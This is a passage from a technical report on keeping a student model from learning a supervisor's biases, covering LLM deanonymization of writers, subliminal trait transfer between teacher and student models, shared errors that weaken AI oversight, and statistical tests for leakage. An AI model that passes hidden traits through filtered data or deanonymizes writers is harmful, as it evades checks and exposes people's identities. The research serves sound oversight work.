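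By late 2026 models could often name the individual writer. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the writer of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews from the 2020 ICML conference. On recent Reddit comments it named the right account 31% of the time, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older. Giving Fable a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy on a sample of the reviews from 55% to 76%. Guessing an outlet should be easier, since a dataset may contain only a few dozen outlets and each publishes far more text than one person can write.

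Recognition depended on how familiar the model was with the writer. Opus 5.5 identified 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but under 2% of texts by authors it rated as unknown. The low rate for unknown authors would not protect the fact-checker's developer, because a student that recognises the famous outlets can infer that the remaining claims probably come from obscure ones.

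A student with a search engine may be able to look up what was withheld, even if it doesn't recognise the source. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. An AI agent that could search the web identified 67% of them, and 90% of the identifications it made were correct. These users had linked their profiles to their real identities before the researchers edited them, so they were probably easier to find than most. Similarly, a student that can search for a claim's exact wording may find the original article and see which outlet published it.

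Models can also recover traits of the writer. *Position* (2025) describes how language models infer a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated the ages of 300 authors from under 0.2% of the numbers in a Qwen model's internal state. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age.

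People cannot always tell whether a cue has been removed. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models that predicted self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, although radiologists generally believe that they cannot see a patient's race in a medical image. No obvious proxy explained the result, as body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and the recorded diseases at most 0.61. In most cases, the models could predict race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and found that the model's features held more information about sex, age and race than the radiologists could read from the images.

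Some attributes are harder to recover. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos but were much less accurate on race, and their race predictions did not carry over well to other hospitals. The models seemed to be relying on other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. This is only slightly reassuring for a developer who wants to hide a cue, because a student can still predict the checker's errors from an indirect clue to the outlet if the clue and the errors are correlated in the training data.

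Developers can also try to remove a trait from the model's internal features. In adversarial training, one part of the network tries to predict the trait from those features, while training pushes the rest of the network to make it fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied this to tweets. Their models predicted either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. The table shows how accurately a separate classifier could then recover a trait of the author, where chance is 50%:

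| Main task and trait | Classifier trained on the tweets | Using the model's features | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

During training, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to about 50%, as if the trait were gone, but a new classifier with the same design could still detect the trait. The networks were small by today's standards, and the race labels were estimated from location and vocabulary, which made race unusually easy to predict from the text.

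### Clues spread over many examples

A developer who checks each example separately can miss what the examples reveal together. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned language models on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The models could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, although no training document named it. Models trained on individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased.

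A student can also reconstruct withheld information from news data. One article may credit a story to a rival outlet, while another repeats several of the rival's sentences without credit. Even if each article is harmless alone, a student trained on both could learn where the sentences came from. To hide an outlet, the developer therefore has to look for duplicates and cross-references across the whole dataset.

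### Traits that pass through a supervisor's output

If the supervisor is a language model, its habits may reach the student even when the student's input contains no trace of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
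2. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask this student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

A student can acquire abilities as well as preferences this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to reproduce the outputs of a random network with 420 parameters. A student acquired some of this ability from 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests.

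Only a small part of the data seems to carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that transfer depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and that ignoring those tokens in training mostly prevents the transfer. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction to love cats acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector as it trains on the teacher's numbers. That vector would have little effect in a model with different internals, which may explain why traits pass mainly between models with a shared origin.

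The evidence on transfer between model families is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found none between OLMo and Qwen models. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, a Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of answers, down from 2.0%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. A Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between Pythia and OLMo models, which differ in architecture and training data. Transfer between families seems to be easier with natural language than with numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work that achieved it with a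 broad range of prompts.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA). It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to its original 9%. Their conclusion may not apply to commercial fine-tuning services, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it trains those models.

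A supervisor that only gives verdicts has far fewer ways to pass on a trait than one that writes text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether scores alone can pass one on. The student wrote invented words or numbers, a judge with a favourite animal scored them, and the student trained only on the scores. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference shifted detectably toward the judge's animal. The shift typically changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by only several per cent, and the student's choices hardly changed. Judges with undesirable dispositions, such as a liking for rude or harsh replies, did affect the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Their judges gave finely graded scores, which carry more information than a plain "true" or "false".

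Subliminal learning might pass on a general disposition, such as trust in well-known outlets, though it would not reveal which outlet published a particular claim. The student could then favour those outlets when it later sees claims with the names attached, even though it never saw a name in training. This is speculative, because none of these experiments involved a supervisor with biased evidence.

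### Models that make the same mistakes

A supervisor and a student can also share errors because they learned from similar text. Suppose a language model labels claims by reading transcripts of the phone calls. When a source is evasive, the model relies on what it learned earlier and labels a popular myth as true. The student sees only the wording of the claim, but it learned the same myth, so it can predict that label. Separating the inputs does not help with a misconception that both models have.

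*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures such overlap by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For yes/no answers, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. The earlier checker and student were each right on 95% of simple claims and 60% of technical ones. They agree on 71% of claims, but would agree on 65% if their errors were independent, so their similarity is (0.7125 − 0.65125)/(1 − 0.65125), or about 0.18. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model gives to its answers.

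In weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, students improved less on tasks where they were more similar to their supervisors. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even in comparisons only between models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

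This evidence is correlational, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. The supervisor and student also read the same questions, so the results do not show how much of the overlap would remain if their inputs were separate. Some would probably disappear along with the misleading wording, but overlap caused by shared false beliefs about the world would remain.

### Whether the student uses what it can recover

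A student that could identify the outlet might still not use that information. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze the features of a model trained only to detect disease, then trained a new final layer on them to predict race. It did so with an AUC of 0.86, which they saw as a warning that the original model might rely on race.

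Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that a model whose features reveal race does not necessarily use race in its predictions. The final layer determines which features affect the prediction, and it may give no weight to the combination that reveals race. They illustrate this with points that vary in colour and shape. A model may need two measurements to tell the colours apart, and the same two measurements, combined differently, may reveal the shapes. Shape can then be recovered from the colour model's features even though it doesn't affect the model's predictions. The two tasks become inseparable only if they need the same combination.

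Features can also contain only part of the information about an attribute. The disease models in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* allowed estimates of a patient's age with an average error of 11 to 12 years, compared with 6.4 years for a model trained directly on age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* links the encoding of age, race and sex to differences in how well models perform across groups, but this link does not prove that the encoding causes them.

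In the fact-checker's case, the labels give a more direct reason to expect the student to use its guess of the outlet. For the earlier claims with true chances of 0.7 and 0.3, learning what the wording shows about the truth reduces the average squared error in predicting the checker's labels by 0.010. Guessing the outlet reduces it by a further 0.004 if the guess is right 70% of the time, and by 0.015 if it is right 90% of the time. A guess that is right 90% of the time therefore helps the student fit the labels more than learning what the wording shows does.

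If the checker's errors did not depend on the outlet, a student would gain no advantage from recognising outlets, and doing so would be harmless. If the errors do depend on the outlet, whether the student learns the cue depends on how easy it is to learn and how long training lasts. Burns and colleagues' students very quickly learned an error based on prompt length, but a faint trace of house style might take much longer to learn. Some models may not need the labels to teach them that outlets matter. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that vision-language models already treat some news outlets as more credible than others, and that this affects their judgments.

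### What the counter-measures leave behind

Rewriting a text removes some of its author's style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the style but keep the meaning. Opus 5.5's success at naming Reddit accounts fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. On a set of private peer reviews, two models' success fell from about 41% to about 15%. Stories and research papers changed least, and familiar authors remained easier to identify. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied news articles and used a model's explanation of how it recognised the author to guide the rewriting. This also made authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning. But an article's choice of facts and sources is part of its meaning, so rewriting tends to leave those clues intact.

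Even partial removal is useful. If rewriting lowers the student's accuracy at guessing outlets from 90% to 75%, the two claims at the start of this section score 0.585 and 0.535, which restores their correct order. Pairs with a gap below 0.30 can still be reversed, but before the rewriting the limit was 0.48.

A coarser summary removes more clues to what was withheld, though summaries also discard evidence about the truth. Desai and colleagues compared three inputs for 34 research papers. Opus 5.5 named one of a paper's authors 76% of the time from the full text, 53% from the title and abstract, and 12% from five keywords. (The comparison is rough, because with the two shorter inputs they asked for researchers who work on the topic instead of the paper's authors.) But if reputable outlets cover bond markets and obscure ones cover celebrities, a single keyword reveals the kind of outlet. Very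 little data can be enough in medicine too. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, and Gichoya and colleagues' models did better than chance on four-by-four-pixel images.

Adversarial training keeps the text and tries to make the student ignore the outlet. Baly and colleagues used it, and also trained the model to represent articles with the same leaning similarly even if they came from different outlets. Both methods made the model more accurate on unfamiliar outlets. Elazar and Goldberg's results suggest that some information about the outlet would remain, and a student whose weights are all still being trained could learn to use it again.

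Choosing a supervisor from a different model family addresses subliminal learning, especially if the supervisor gives only verdicts. It does little about shared misconceptions, since models from different developers also make similar mistakes. A different brand also doesn't guarantee a different origin. When Desai and colleagues asked three leading models which company's model had written a text, the three models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. This is consistent with Anthropic's reports that both companies trained models on Claude's outputs.

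If the labels do not exist yet, the developer can instead hide the outlet from the checker, who then decides from the phone call alone. The student may still guess the outlet, but this no longer helps it predict whether the checker trusted a famous name. The student could still learn any errors that vary with the subject.

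## Testing whether the separation holds

A developer who has hidden the outlet from the student can test two claims. The stronger claim is that, given the truth, the student's view is independent of all the supervisor's evidence. The weaker claim, which is enough to preserve the ranking, is that the student's view does not predict the supervisor's label among examples with the same correct label.

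The stronger claim can fail while the weaker one holds. If the checker decides from the phone call alone but keeps the outlet's name in its file, house style predicts part of the file but not the verdicts. A developer who tested only the stronger claim would then reject a good separation. Testing the stronger claim also requires a record of everything the supervisor used, which rarely exists for a phone call. Such a record is still useful for tracing a leak. If wording predicts the verdicts on false claims, the developer can look for items in the record that the wording also predicts.

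### Why the test needs correct labels

A claim's wording and its verdict are related even without leakage, because both depend on whether the claim is true. To find leakage, the developer therefore has to compare claims with the same correct label, which requires an audit sample.

Several labellers can sometimes substitute for correct labels. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove that three better-than-chance judges are enough to recover each judge's error rates for every kind of input, provided that their errors are independent given the input and the truth. Two judges are generally not enough. But the three judges' verdicts cannot show how far their errors are from being independent. In a simulation where the judges' errors became more dependent, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.009 to 0.034, while that of an estimate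 using human checks of a random 10% of cases stayed below 0.01.

The audit labels also have to be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates measured against an imperfect auditor show how often the judge agrees with the auditor. The paper gives a correction, but notes that it assumes the auditor's errors are independent of the judge's.

Random audit errors can look like leakage. In the earlier example, where the wording always implies a 0.1 or a 0.9 chance that a claim is true, an auditor might mislabel a random 10% of the claims. Among the claims this auditor calls false, the checker would pass 55% of those with trustworthy wording and 31% of the others. This gap would appear without any leakage, because half of the trustworthy-sounding claims in this group are actually true. An auditor who shares the checker's trust in reputable outlets would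 instead hide a real leak, by calling true many of the false claims that the checker wrongly passed.

### Comparing claims within each class

When the truth is a yes or a no, the developer can run an ordinary independence test within each class. For example, the developer can take the claims that an audit found false and shuffle the checker's verdicts among them. Shuffling breaks any link between wording and verdict and changes nothing else, so if there was no link, the real data should look like the shuffled data.

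Finding a link in text takes a trained model. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a general way to test whether two sets of examples differ, by training a classifier to tell them apart. Here the two sets are the false claims that the checker passed and the false claims that it rejected. The procedure is:

1. Draw claims at random and establish their correct labels.
2. Separate the true claims from the false ones, and split each group into a training half and a test half.
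3. On the training half, train a model to predict the checker's verdict from the wording.
4. On the test half, compare its predictions with the base rate, which is the checker's overall pass rate for that class.
5. Shuffle the verdicts in the test half many times and repeat the comparison. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as good as the real one, the wording probably predicts the verdict.

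The two halves must stay separate because a flexible model can memorise the verdicts it trains on. *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Independence Test for High Dimension Data* (2021) uses the training half to find the most promising signal. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) argues that tests that split the data are unsuitable for small datasets because they cannot use the full sample, and that tests based on accuracy have low power.

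Accuracy can miss a leak altogether. The table compares the base rate with a model that knows every outlet in the running example:

| Measure | False claims, base rate | False claims, outlet known | True claims, base rate | True claims, outlet known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Average squared error | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

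The checker passes most true claims from both kinds of outlet, so "passed" is the best guess for a true claim, and knowing the outlet doesn't make that guess more accurate. For false claims from reputable outlets, either guess is right half the time, so knowing the outlet doesn't improve accuracy on false claims either. The AUC does show the leak. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that any classifier has an AUC of one half under independence, even if one verdict is much more common than the other.

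*Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) tests how often a model agrees with held-out labels, and needs correct labels only to estimate the overall error rates. If the errors are class-conditional, no model can agree more often than someone who knows each example's true class and always guesses the most common label for that class. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images in 14 categories, this limit was about 62%. A network trained on half of the images agreed with 84% of the remaining labels, so it must have learned some of the errors. For the fact-checker, the limit is (80% + 70%)/2 = 75%. Even a student given both the truth and the outlet of every claim would only match this limit, so the test could never expose the outlet leak.

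Audits of real labels tend to find that the errors depend on the input, at least when the labeller and the model have the same input. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) tested human labels for the pictures in CIFAR-100 and found strong evidence that the errors depended on the picture (p = 5 × 10⁻¹⁶). In about half of the 100 classes, however, the test could not distinguish the errors from class-conditional noise, perhaps partly because each class has much less data to test. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three language-model judges that decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on the web. The judges missed 12% to 16% of the successes among the shortest runs but 52% to 82% among the longest. A student trained on their verdicts would learn to mark long runs as failures if it could see their length.

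### How many claims to audit

Suppose the student guesses 90% of outlets correctly. The checker then passes 46% of the false claims that seem to come from reputable outlets and 14% of those that seem to come from obscure ones. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of audited false claims needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

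where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average. The table shows how n grows as the leak gets smaller. The last column gives the widest gap in true chances that the leak can reverse, for two claims equally far above and below one half.

| Outlets guessed correctly | False-alarm rates | False claims per group | Widest gap reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46% and 14% | 31 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 40% and 20% | 82 | 0.30 |
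| 56% | 32.5% and 27.5% | about 1,300 | 0.08 |

The leaks that cost most to find are therefore also the least harmful.

The full audit has to be larger than these numbers because it covers two groups and includes true claims as well as false ones. If half of all claims are false, the developer has to audit about 120 random claims for the first row and 5,300 for the last. The developer also has to test separately for misses, which are true claims that the checker rejects. With 90% of outlets guessed correctly, the checker rejects 12% of the true claims that seem to come from reputable outlets and 28% of those that seem to come from obscure ones. Detecting that difference takes about 97 true claims per group. All of this assumes that the developer already knows which groups to compare. A model that first has to discover the pattern needs more data.

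Checking every kind of input separately is usually impractical. Ameur and colleagues divided agents' runs into 48 kinds by length, task type and tool use, and required at least five correct labels for successes and five for failures in each kind. With 600 labelled runs, the kinds that met this requirement covered only 21% of the runs they wanted to evaluate, and with 4,800 they covered 80%.

A small audit can find no difference even when the separation has failed. If the two false-alarm rates come out equal, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±23 percentage points with 31 claims per group and ±10 with 160. A developer should decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable and audit enough claims to exclude anything larger.

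Auditing a few more claims whenever the result is unclear makes the usual intervals unreliable. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases each, recalculating a standard 95% interval after every case. The interval contained the true value every time in only 54% of the audits. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

Du, Ling and Zhou (2011), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, show how misleading very small samples can be. They wanted to know whether a developer can check the two assumptions of co-training before using it, and defined a measure for each:

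- The sufficiency measure is how far the worst of three classifiers falls short of perfect accuracy. Two of the classifiers use one view each and the third uses both.
- The independence measure comes from predicting each feature of one view from the whole of the other, separately within each class. It is the largest gain in accuracy over always guessing that feature's commonest value.

Blum and Mitchell's web pages scored 0.12 for sufficiency and 0.15 for independence, where lower is better on both measures. Du and colleagues consider these values small enough to explain why co-training works on these pages.

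They then split the features of 30 standard datasets at random, 20 times each. Co-training helped in 137 of the 600 splits, hurt in 132 and made no significant difference in 331. It always helped when sufficiency was below 0.08 and independence was below 0.22, but every split in that range came from two datasets, and the web pages fall outside it.

Du and colleagues calculated all these values from complete sets of correct labels. When they used fewer than 20 labelled examples per dataset, the independence measure was about zero for 28 of the 30 datasets, because dependence rarely shows up in so few examples. Choosing the split that looked best on these small samples helped co-training on 8 datasets and hurt it on 5. The same search with all the labels helped on 13 and hurt on 1. They also measured dependence one feature at a time, which can miss a pattern that involves several features.

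### When the search finds nothing

A failed search for a leak shows only that one model did not find one with the data it had. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, make this point about a common check on datasets, in which a model sees only part of each example. Good performance shows that the dataset can be solved in an unintended way, but poor performance doesn't rule out such a shortcut.

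They demonstrated this on a task where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence, so that A with B meant "implies", A with F meant "contradicts" and A with D meant "neither". Neither code word reveals the answer alone, but a model that sees both can get every answer right. The original data contained a subtler shortcut. A model that read only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, often a seemingly useless word such as "camera", raised this to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples the model had failed. Another dataset, SWAG, used wrong answers that had fooled a set of weaker models, but the stronger model BERT solved it easily.

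A developer who tests for leakage faces the same problem if the testing model is weaker than the student. A small model may miss an outlet's style that the student can recognise. Even a copy of the student is at a disadvantage, because it trains on only a few hundred audited claims, while the student may train on hundreds of thousands of labels.

The developer can, however, do most of the search without correct labels. If the suspected cue is recorded, as the outlet's name is, the developer can train a strong model on every available claim to guess the cue from the wording. The audit then only has to compare verdicts on claims that seem to come from reputable outlets with verdicts on claims that seem to come from obscure ones, which requires the sample sizes in the table above.

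If the developer doesn't know what to look for, they can use the student to test the separation. They train it on all the checker's labels, then check whether its scores on audited claims outside the training data predict the checker's verdicts, separately for true claims and false ones. If the weaker claim holds, the AUC should be 0.5 in each group. Suppose the wording always implies a 0.1 or a 0.9 chance of being true and the student's input includes the outlet's name. A student that fits the labels perfectly will then have an AUC of 0.70 among false claims and 0.63 among true ones. The test covers only what the student has learned so far, so the developer should repeat it after further training or with a stronger student.

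### When the truth is a matter of degree

Shuffling within a class works because many claims share the same correct label. If the truth is a number, such as an article's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100, perhaps no two articles have the same value. The developer then has to compare articles of similar accuracy and assume that the remaining differences don't matter.

Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose the truth is continuous and a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time in every situation where independence holds. Then the test has at most a 5% chance of detecting dependence in any situation where independence fails, however large the sample. This limit applies even if the supervisor's label is only yes or no, because the difficulty comes from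 the truth being continuous.

The idea of the proof is to hide one variable inside another:

1. Start with data in which the student's view and the supervisor's score are dependent given the truth, and suppose that a test detects this more than 5% of the time.
2. Encode the student's view as digits and write them far down the decimal expansion of the truth (the proof uses binary digits). An accuracy of 72.4 becomes 72.4000…, followed by those digits.
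3. Independence now holds. The altered truth already reveals the student's view completely, so the supervisor's score has nothing to add.
4. The numbers have hardly changed, so the test still reports dependence more than 5% of the time. It is therefore not valid in every situation where independence holds.

Shah and Peters illustrated the theorem with two quantities that follow the same wavy function of the truth, each with its own random noise:

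f(z) = exp(−z²/2) × sin(az)

The two quantities are independent given the truth z for every value of a, but a larger a makes the ripples finer. Their own test, the generalised covariance measure, predicts each quantity from the truth and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. When the ripples are too fine for the prediction model to learn, they remain in both sets of errors and produce a false correlation. At each sample size (100, 1,000 and 10,000), some value of a pushed the test's false alarm rate above 5%.

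This rules out a universal guarantee, but not useful tests. A checker's scores probably change smoothly with an article's accuracy rather than depending on its thirtieth decimal place. A developer willing to assume this can use the generalised covariance measure if both predictions are good enough.

In practice, poor predictions are the main problem. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) studied a popular family of tests based on kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two examples are. In two simulations, prediction errors raised the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to 21% and 10%. More test data makes this worse unless the predictions also improve, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the prediction errors.

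He and colleagues also found a tradeoff between sensitivity and false alarms. A checker might overrate long articles when they are accurate and underrate them when they are inaccurate. If the two effects cancel on average, the generalised covariance measure misses them. A kernel that compares only articles of similar accuracy can detect them, but the developer has to choose its width, which sets how similar the articles must be. Choosing the width that gives the strongest signal can pick up the prediction models' errors instead of real dependence. In their simulations, some widths caused many more false alarms when the prediction models had trained on 200 examples, but not when they had trained on 1,000.

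The problem remains if the developer sorts the articles into two classes, accurate and inaccurate, but wants the student to learn the full scale. The accurate class would include articles at 55 and 95. Those at 95 probably name more sources and get higher scores from the checker, so the text would predict the checker's score within the class even without leakage.

### When the truth is a text

In some tasks the correct answer is a text, such as an expert's summary of a report. A test that holds this text fixed usually replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (Thams and Lundborg, 2026) shows that this can create false dependence if the embedding leaves out something that affects both of the variables under test. Embedding those two variables does not create false dependence and only makes the test less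 sensitive. A developer can therefore embed the student's view and the supervisor's evidence, but embedding the correct answer risks a false result.

In one test, a small language model wrote a reader's comment and a newsletter summary for each of 3,000 forum posts, using separate calls so that the two were independent given the post. The sentiments of the comment and summary had a correlation of 0.52. Adjusting for the post should have reduced this to zero, but adjusting for either of two standard embeddings of the post left a correlation of 0.22 or 0.23. Adjusting for the model's own internal representation of the post worked no better.

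A developer can allow for this by stating how much information the embedding might be missing. Suppose that predictions from the embedding have a squared error at most 10% larger than predictions from the full text. The embedding alone could then produce a correlation of up to 0.09. An observed correlation of 0.12, with a standard error of 0.02, would be overwhelming evidence of dependence without this allowance, but with it the p-value is 0.07. The developer cannot confirm from the data that 10% is enough.

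Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, applied such tests to summaries of speeches in the German parliament. Summaries by both language models they tested revealed more about the speaker's party group and gender than the speeches did. The models were given only the speeches, so the extra information must have come from their training, perhaps because they had memorised some of the speeches. A model that rewrites claims to hide the outlet might add clues about it in the same way. Simnacher and colleagues first checked their embeddings in simulations, but Thams and Lundborg's results suggest the embeddings could still account for some of the dependence.

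The developer can avoid embedding the truth by finding several examples that share it exactly. Thams and Lundborg did this with 49,050 Reddit replies to 18,743 comments, comparing only replies to the same comment. The fact-checker could likewise judge several outlets' versions of the same claim, making a new phone call for each, and the developer could shuffle the verdicts among the versions. This would reveal leakage through an outlet's house style, but not through the subject, which is the same in every version.

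## What the restricted view costs

Hiding evidence from the student also prevents it from learning what that evidence shows about the truth. In the running example the student lost nothing, because reputable and obscure outlets were right equally often. Real outlets probably differ in how often they are right, so a developer has to weigh what the student loses by not knowing the outlet against the errors it avoids.

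### When withholding pays

Let F be the full input and R the restricted input, which is F with something removed. Let f(F) be the true probability that an example with full input F is positive. Let bias(F) be the supervisor's average error on such examples, so that the supervisor labels them positive with probability f(F) + bias(F). Suppose each student fits the labels as well as its input allows. A student's excess error is its average squared error minus the average squared error of predicting f(F).

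The full-view student learns f + bias, so its excess error is

E[bias²]

where E means the average over examples. The restricted student learns the average of f + bias over everything it cannot see. It goes wrong in two ways, by replacing f with the average of f among examples that look alike to it, and by keeping the average bias of those examples. Squaring the sum of the two errors also produces a cross term. That term averages to zero, because among examples that look alike the first error is positive as much as negative while the second stays the same. The excess error is therefore

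E[Var(f | R)] + E[(E[bias | R])²]

Var(f | R) measures how much the true chance still varies among examples with the same restricted input. The full-view student's excess error splits in a similar way:

E[bias²] = E[Var(bias | R)] + E[(E[bias | R])²]

The last term is the same for both students, so withholding reduces the error exactly when

E[Var(f | R)] < E[Var(bias | R)]

Hiding evidence from the student helps only if the hidden part explains more of the supervisor's error than of the truth. Li and Cai's two worlds are consistent with this. Withholding the feature v helped only in the world where v explained more of the supervisor's error than of the true score.

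Now let the outlet matter. Take a claim whose wording gives it an even chance of being true, and which is equally likely to come from either kind of outlet. If reputable outlets are right about such claims 60% of the time and obscure ones 40%, the checker passes 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 74% of the first and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 34% of the second. Its average errors are +14 and −6 points. The table gives the excess errors for this case and three others:

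| True claims, reputable | True claims, obscure | Excess error with the outlet | Excess error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0250 | 0.0025 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.0177 | 0.0045 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.0116 | 0.0116 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.0034 | 0.0409 |

Removing the outlet's name helps only if reputation shifts the chance of truth by less than 10 points either way. At that break-even point, the checker's pass rates differ by 40 points and the true rates by 20. More generally, withholding a cue with two equally common values helps if the supervisor reacts to it more than twice as strongly as the truth warrants, or in the wrong direction. If the supervisor exaggerates a useful cue by only half, keeping the cue is better than removing it.

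The limit is a little lower for claims that sound true, at about 7 points when the wording implies a 90% chance of being true, because the checker treats true claims from the two kinds of outlet more alike than false ones. The limit also applies only to uncorrected scores, because a developer who knew the bias for every kind of input could subtract it and keep the outlet as an input.

When the student ranks claims and is not given the outlet, it ties any two that are worded identically. Adding the outlet breaks those ties but also causes the student to put some other pairs in the wrong order.

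To apply the rule, the developer can calculate the checker's pass rates from the existing labels but needs an audit sample to estimate the true rates. With 100 audited claims from each kind of outlet, the 95% interval for the difference between the true rates is about ±14 points. That is precise enough to recognise a worthless cue or a very good one, but not to tell which side of the limit a close case falls on.

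The checker's labels cannot replace the audit. In the first row of the table, knowing the outlet reduces the squared error in predicting the checker's verdicts by 0.0225, although the outlet does not help predict the truth. A developer who judged inputs by how well they predict the labels would therefore keep every cue that misled the supervisor.

### Hiding the market price

Afifi and colleagues measured the loss from withholding a very informative piece of evidence. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to research and forecast 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, then tested it on 265 others. Polymarket is a betting site where the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. They chose questions with a price between 10% and 90% at the cut-off date, hid the price from the model during training, and blocked betting sites from its searches.

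When the researchers made the price available, the forecasters had Brier scores (lower is better) between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the crowd's 0.189, and none reliably beat the crowd. On the same questions, hiding the price worsened the scores of four leading commercial models by 0.055 to 0.075, and those of the Qwen model by about 0.04 both before and after training. These losses are several times larger than any training effect the researchers measured. On the 104 test questions with a price between 30% and 70%, the trained model scored 0.274 without the price and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.281. Both did worse than the crowd, which scored 0.232, and worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

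The rule gives only a rough sense of how large this is, because the forecasters were far from ideal. If each had made ideal use of what it saw, the loss in Brier score would equal E[Var(f | R)], and a loss of 0.055 to 0.075 would mean that the price typically moved the best estimate by 23 to 27 percentage points. With a fallible supervisor, hiding the price would help only if the supervisor's errors varied with the price by more than that.

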